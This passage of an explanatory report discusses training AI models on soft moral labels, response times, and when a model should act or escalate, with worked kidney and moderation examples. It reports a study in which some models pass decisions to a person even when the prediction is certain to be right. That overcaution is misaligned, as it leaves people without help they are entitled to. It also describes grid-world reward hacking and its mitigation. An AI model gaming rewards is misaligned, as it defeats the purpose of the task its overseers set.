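*Agreement Is Not Alignment* analysed anonymized answers only in aggregate and did not try to infer annotators' personal characteristics. A developer who estimates each annotator's caution, speed and calibration can't follow the same policy, because those estimates profile individuals. One compromise is to calculate the labels on a secure system, release only the results and delete the raw response times once the tests are complete.

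### Matching answers without matching reasons

Even if the data pass all these tests, a model trained on them may not be uncertain for the same reasons as people. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* compared people's and models' labels and reasons on 500 moral questions. Three leading models matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of the questions. For some questions, people and models also chose their reasons from ten moral principles, such as avoiding harm and keeping promises. The researchers measured overlap as the number of principles that both chose divided by the number that either chose. Across all the models tested, the overlap with people was 0.35 for everyday wrongdoing and 0.24 for questions about excuses.

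These figures alone do not show much of a difference, because people's overlap with each other was only 0.42 and 0.27. The models differed more clearly from people in the reasons they favoured. When judging excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%). In one example, a driver says they don't have to pay a toll because they stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant, while every model called it morally wrong.

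The reasons that models or people give for an answer may not be the ones that produced it. When Wu secretly swapped people's recorded preferences, they failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

A model could match people's uncertainty in a similarly superficial way. Suppose annotators split 60/40 in favour of A because they are torn between A's dependents and B's longer wait. A model might match this split exactly by giving A a probability of 0.6, but only because it has learned that cases mentioning children are usually close. If the case were changed so that both patients had waited equally long, 95% of annotators might choose A while the model stayed at 0.6.

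The developer can look for such failures by giving the model the edited cases from Test 5 and checking whether its probabilities change when people's answers do. Annotators can also say which consideration favoured each patient, so the developer knows what to edit.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| People switch as often after fast answers as after slow ones. | The times do not reflect doubt, or there are too few repeats. | Collect more repeats, and drop the times if the result holds. |
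| The signal stops predicting switches after controlling for length. | Reading time, or more conflict in longer cases | Compare versions of equal length with and without a conflict. |
| Shuffled times work as well as real ones. | The gain comes from the training method or from softer labels in general. | Drop the times and keep the method if it helps. |
| Annotators answer slowly but report high confidence. | Careful reading, reluctance or AI help | Ask about the delay and check whether they left the window. |
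| Difficulty rises equally with moral and factual doubt. | The rating measures doubt in general. | Ask about missing facts separately. |
| The same pause predicts fewer switches in one group. | Reading in a second language, age or assistive technology | Calibrate the times by group or leave them out. |
| Many answers arrive just before the time limit. | The limit cuts deliberation short. | Remove the limit and collect the times again. |
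| Response times change suddenly between batches. | New pay rules, or annotators have learned how the developer uses the times | Separate pay from speed and exclude the affected times. |
| The model matches people's split but does not respond to edits. | It has learned superficial cues. | Collect people's reasons and train on edited cases. |

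## How a model should act on graded moral labels

A model trained on soft labels may learn that 60% of people would give a kidney to patient A. Someone still has to decide what the model should do with that number when a hospital asks for a recommendation. Most current models avoid the problem by giving one answer, even where people are divided.

### What models do where people hesitate

In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues found that most of their 28 models were uncertain in ambiguous moral scenarios. Seven models, six of them commercial, had clear preferences, and their answers split about 80 to 20 on average. Later models mostly resemble those seven. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models on 302 scenarios from the same collection. Newer models were generally more decisive, usually in favour of obeying the moral rule at stake.

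*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models from 2024 and 2025 would decline to choose between kidney patients when given the option, using cases from McElfresh and colleagues' work on indecision. When everyone had to choose, people picked the less popular patient 17% of the time, and the models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. This comparison is a little unfair, because the 17% comes from many people with different views, while each model is a single respondent. A better test is how often they flipped a coin when they were allowed to. Models rarely did, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which did so most often, flipped far less than people. Replacing the coin with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference.

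The researchers then trained four open models on 3,960 human decisions. Before training, none ever flipped the coin. Afterwards they flipped it often, but over 60% of their flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. If people flip about 30% of the time, as in McElfresh and colleagues' first study, a model flipping at random would make about 70% of its flips where the person had chosen a patient. The models seem to have learned to flip the coin, but to have learned little about when to do it. They also had no information about whose answer they were predicting, and each training example recorded one decision as correct. Dickerson and colleagues suggest training on the distribution of human choices instead.

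A model can also look undecided for reasons unrelated to moral ambiguity. Sauter and Schirmer asked 132 people about 20 of their scenarios. People's answers split between 30/70 and 70/30 on 60% of the scenarios, while answers from the newer GPT and Claude models split that evenly on at most 20%. Two older models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, had close splits about as often as people did, but often on different scenarios. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that the older models' indecision is random noise and not a response to real ambiguity.

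The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Llama 2 matched people's leanings on 6 of the 20 scenarios and Mistral on 7, compared with 9 for Claude 3 Haiku, which is described in the paper as mirroring human hesitation. Llama 2 also gave unusually many refusals and invalid answers. The researchers entered 0.5 whenever a model gave no valid answer to one form of a question, so some of Llama 2's apparent indecision may be refusal. None of the 22 models predicted the human splits well. The best had a cross-entropy of 0.743, which is worse than the 0.693 that always answering 50/50 would have given.

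Before acting on a probability near 0.5, a developer should check that it stays there when the dilemma is reworded. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, edited 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum. Superficial edits changed 7.5% of models' verdicts, within the 4–13% range of verdicts that changed without any edits. Telling the same story from another point of view changed 24.3%. If a model favours whoever tells the story, its average over both versions may be close to 0.5 regardless of how hard the case is.

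### Six things a model could do

| Policy | Where it suits | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in proportion | Simulating a survey | Like cases get different treatment. |
| Choose the likelier option | Small, correctable decisions | The same minority loses every time. |
| Present both sides | Advice to someone who will decide | Equal space can suggest that the arguments are equally good. |
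| Ask a question | Missing facts, or a choice that depends on the user's values | Questions can become a way to avoid answering. |
| Defer to a person | Grave or irreversible decisions | The person may have no better grounds for deciding. |
| Take the cautious act | When one option keeps the others open | Delay can also do harm. |

A model makes worse individual decisions if it picks answers in proportion to the label, even though this seems faithful to it. In a 60/40 case, a model that picks A 60% of the time agrees with a randomly chosen person 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% if it always picks A. In a 95/5 case, one in every twenty of its decisions would be something 95% of people think is wrong. A lottery between two patients with equal claims may be fair, but its odds should be even, whatever share of people prefer one patient.

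*Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) proposes simple rules for choosing among such policies. If uncertainty is high, the system warns the user and refers them to an expert. If it is medium, the system gives a partial answer and suggests checking with a person, and if it is low, it answers fully with a disclaimer. Users can easily understand these rules, and a developer can change them without retraining the model. However, the action depends only on the level of uncertainty, so a question about a birthday present would get the same response as an equally uncertain question about a transplant.

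### Stakes and reversibility

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, include the stakes in their rule. Let p be the probability that the model's choice matches what the responsible person would want. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of an error, while asking has a fixed cost in time and effort. The model should act if

p ≥ 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error)

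Suppose a volunteer group's assistant has to fill the last place on a first-aid course. The label is 60/40 in favour of the person who signed up first, over someone who missed the previous course through illness. Asking the organiser takes five minutes. Fixing a mistake takes about ten minutes of apologies and rearranging, because the course runs again next month. The threshold for acting without asking is therefore 1 − 5/10 = 0.5. Since 0.6 is above it, the assistant should choose the first person and tell the organiser how it chose.

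In the second case, 95% of people would give a kidney to patient A rather than patient B. Surgeons cannot take the kidney back after the transplant. If a wrong allocation is 1,000 times as bad as using some of the transplant team's time, the threshold for acting without asking is 0.999, so the model should refer this 95/5 case to the team, even though it should decide the 60/40 case itself. In general, acting on a 60/40 label makes sense only if an error is less than 2.5 times as bad as asking. For a 95/5 label, the limit is 20 times.

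Reversibility matters even when the initial harm is the same. Suppose a model is 95% sure that a post breaks a forum's rules against cruelty, and that wrongly removing a post is 40 times as bad as asking a moderator. The model should remove the post only if it is more than 97.5% sure, so it should ask. Now suppose authors can appeal, and moderators quickly restore 90% of wrongly removed posts, which makes those errors only twice as bad as asking. The average error is then 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.8 times as bad as asking, so the threshold falls to about 83% and the model can remove the post.

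The rule assumes that the person who answers is right. That is reasonable for the tasks in the paper's main experiments, such as predicting which of two films a user would prefer, because the user's answer defines success. But in a moral case that splits people 60/40, a random colleague's answer is just one more sample from the same divided population. The model should instead ask someone with the authority to decide or a stake in the outcome. It also needs a fallback if nobody replies, because some decisions are urgent, such as allocating a donated kidney before it deteriorates.

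Assigning the same severity to every error may not be enough either. If wrongly passing over B would be ten times as bad as wrongly passing over A, the developer should calculate the expected loss from each choice separately, as Ruth did. Soft labels do not show how severe each error would be, and estimating that is partly a moral judgment.

Models do not reliably follow such a rule by default. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and let them act on it or pass the decision to a person. They estimated that GPT-5-mini would pass on half of its decisions when the accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano when it was about 91%. For two other models the estimate was over 100%, meaning they would usually pass on the decision even if the prediction were certain to be right. So a company that switched models could change its policy on moral risk without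 noticing.

Instructions helped some models. When the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for asking, GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and asking 65% of the time. This rose to 87% when the researchers stated the penalties and let the model reason at greater length. Training a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to work out the expected penalty step by step brought its score close to 100%, including on a type of task that was not in its training data. But the prompt gave the model the probability needed for this calculation. When the prompt left it out, the model made up a value and its score fell to about 84%. A well-calibrated model trained on soft labels could supply this probability, though an overconfident one would act too often.

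### Discounting uncertain rewards

A developer can also build caution into training. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the score of an action when its value is uncertain or people disagree about it:

adjusted score = μ / (1 + λ(α·σ_model + β·σ_human))

Here μ is the average estimate of the action's value, σ_model is the spread among several estimates by the model, and σ_human is the spread among annotators. The other symbols set the strength of the penalty. With the paper's settings (λ = 2, α = β = 0.5), the denominator is 1 plus the two spreads.

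The main test used a grid in which an agent had to reach a goal worth 10 points. Trap squares gave 4 points per visit, although visiting them defeated the purpose of the task. On the largest grid, discounting for uncertainty cut trap visits over the last 100 rounds by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274. On a smaller grid, an ordinary agent visited the trap 16 times per round. Measuring human disagreement and model uncertainty without discounting for them reduced this to 13.5. Discounting for human disagreement alone reduced it to 9, for model uncertainty alone to 4, and for both to almost zero.

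The human disagreement was simulated, however, and one of the three artificial annotators gave much noisier scores to traps than to other squares, so disagreement marked the traps in advance. Avoiding them also didn't guarantee success. The agent's average true score was −4.0, the score it would get by wandering for all 40 steps without reaching the goal. The other tests used simulated walking robots, so the method is untested on language models and moral judgments.

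The formula would need changes before a developer could use it on moral reward scores. Suppose reply X has a score of 8, which the formula divides by 2 for uncertainty, while reply Y has a score of 3 and no uncertainty. X wins by 4 to 3. Adding 10 to both original scores makes no difference to a Bradley–Terry model, but Y then wins by 13 to 9 after discounting. Singha shows that uncertainty lowers an action's score only when the original score is positive. When the score is negative, uncertainty raises it, so an uncertain harm of −8 becomes −4 and ranks above a harm of −5 with no uncertainty.

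Disagreement is also a poor reason to avoid some actions. In the college-admissions example, the reply about the Pell Grant had the highest average value, 5.2, but a spread of 2.4, because the grant mattered a great deal to a minority of students. The reply with essay tips had an average of 4.4 and a spread of 1.2. Discounting for human disagreement alone lowers the grant reply to 1.5 and the essay tips to 2.0, so the model would favor the essay tips, and the students who most need help would miss the information about the grant.

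### What developers ask of their models

Developers' guidelines treat moral uncertainty as a matter of judgment. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to hold calibrated uncertainty across ethical views instead of adopting one fixed framework. It also asks them to keep a strong default towards conventional behaviour, and warns that even-handedness does not justify false balance. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to give the strongest arguments for each position, and to give each one attention according to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it.

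These instructions suit conversation better than action. A chatbot can explain why people disagree about who should get a kidney, but a system that allocates kidneys has to choose a patient or refer the case to someone else. A view can also be widely accepted without being well supported. If 95% of people hold a view for bad reasons, a soft label measures only how many people accept it.

### Human doubt is not always moral evidence

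A calibrated soft label of 0.7 means that people choose A in about 70% of such cases. To treat that figure as the probability that A is right, a developer needs some reason to think that people's judgments track what is right in cases of that kind.

Annotators sometimes hesitate for a good reason. If informed people with nothing to gain remain torn after careful thought, a model should probably not be certain. But hesitation is a sign of prejudice if an annotator hesitates over whether a landlord should accept a family, then answers at once when the family has a different ethnicity. Self-interest may make another annotator hesitate over whether wealthy people should pay more for a public service, because he would have to pay. A third may find an unfamiliar burial custom disturbing until someone explains it.

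A developer can look for these causes by changing one detail of a test case at a time, such as the family's ethnicity, who pays, or whether the custom is explained. If doubt appears or disappears with a detail that should not matter morally, that doubt should not soften the label. The test cannot find every bias, because the developer has to know which details are irrelevant, and people disagree about that too.

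A confident label can be just as misleading when the people behind it share a prejudice. In many societies, most people with a say once accepted slavery, and a label calibrated to their answers would have given high confidence to the wrong answer. Asking more people corrects for independent mistakes but not for a shared prejudice. Discounting for disagreement wouldn't help either, because people who share a prejudice agree. Singha acknowledges that the method would preserve discriminatory preferences if the feedback expressed them consistently.

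People also judge others by how long they hesitate. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock and colleagues (2000) described a hospital administrator deciding whether to save a boy's life or save the hospital a large sum of money. They call this a taboo trade-off because it sets something people regard as sacred against money. Participants thought less of the administrator if he deliberated for a long time, even when he saved the boy. In a tragic trade-off, where he could save only one of two boys, long deliberation made him look better.

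Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2013) found in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* that people judged a good decision more favourably, and a bad one more harshly, if the person had made it quickly. A quick choice suggests that the person had few reservations.

These findings give annotators a reason to adjust their response times if they think someone is watching. They might pause over the two kidney patients to show respect, and quickly reject an offer to buy a place on the waiting list, whatever they privately think. The findings also affect how a model should answer. If someone asks whether to report a colleague who is abusing a child, carefully surveying both sides would be a moral failure. But instantly condemning a hospital for saving money can hide a real question, because that money might pay for other patients' treatment and someone has to set the budget.

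### False certainty and false balance

Hard labels inherit the same errors and can make them worse. If prejudice leads 60% of annotators to choose A, a soft label records 0.6 for A, while a majority vote records only A and hides the dissent. A model trained on the majority label can then become more certain than any of the annotators were. Dickerson and colleagues warn that a model that always gives the same recommendation can make one option look authoritative and leave people less able to contest it. A model's overconfidence can also affect far more people than one person's, because the model may repeat its answer to millions.

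Sauter and Schirmer suspect that preference training has made commercial models more decisive by penalising non-committal replies. Their comparison of finished models cannot establish the cause, because newer models also differ from older ones in many other ways. But the explanation is credible, because hard labels push scores further apart even when the choice was close. That effect is a strong argument for using soft labels in cases that remain difficult after reflection.

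A graded label is a weak reason to give both sides equal space. When opinion splits 95 to 5, two equally long paragraphs would suggest a much closer dispute than there is. Giving the minority 5% of the space would be no better, since a good argument may take longer to explain than a bad one. The model should report the division of opinion separately from the reasons. It could say that most people asked would favour A, explain the best objection and then say how strong it finds that objection. It should also say who was asked. Of the 132 people in Sauter and Schirmer's survey, 86% had a European cultural background, so their answers would not justify a claim about what humanity thinks.

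### Which cases should keep a hard label

A hard label is appropriate when strong reasons support the answer regardless of the vote, and the remaining doubt comes from something that should not count. Torturing a prisoner for amusement is wrong even if some annotators choose the other answer, and so is refusing a family a home because of their ethnicity, even if many annotators hesitate. Cases where one kidney patient ranks higher on every relevant feature can also keep a hard label, provided people agree that those features are relevant.

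The choice between A, who has dependents, and B, who has waited seven years, should keep its soft label, as should most cases of assisted dying or of loyalty to a friend against honesty to an employer. High stakes alone do not justify a hard label, but they may justify a fixed rule that a person must make the decision. Such a rule limits what the model does and leaves the moral question open.

A majority vote of annotators should not decide which cases get hard labels, because those labels have to hold even when the majority is wrong. The developer should not decide alone either, because it has a commercial interest in avoiding controversy and may share its staff's blind spots. For kidney allocation, patients, transplant doctors and the public body that sets the allocation rules should all take part in the decision. Doctors can settle the medical facts, but their training gives them no special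 authority over how much a patient's dependents should count.

The same group should set the penalties that determine when the model must ask, because a soft label with a carelessly chosen threshold can do as much damage as a wrong hard label. It should make both decisions before seeing how they affect the model's test scores, and publish its reasons. The developer should also store annotators' original answers beside every hard label. If 30% of annotators disagreed with a label, later reviewers can ask those annotators why and change the label if their reasons are good.
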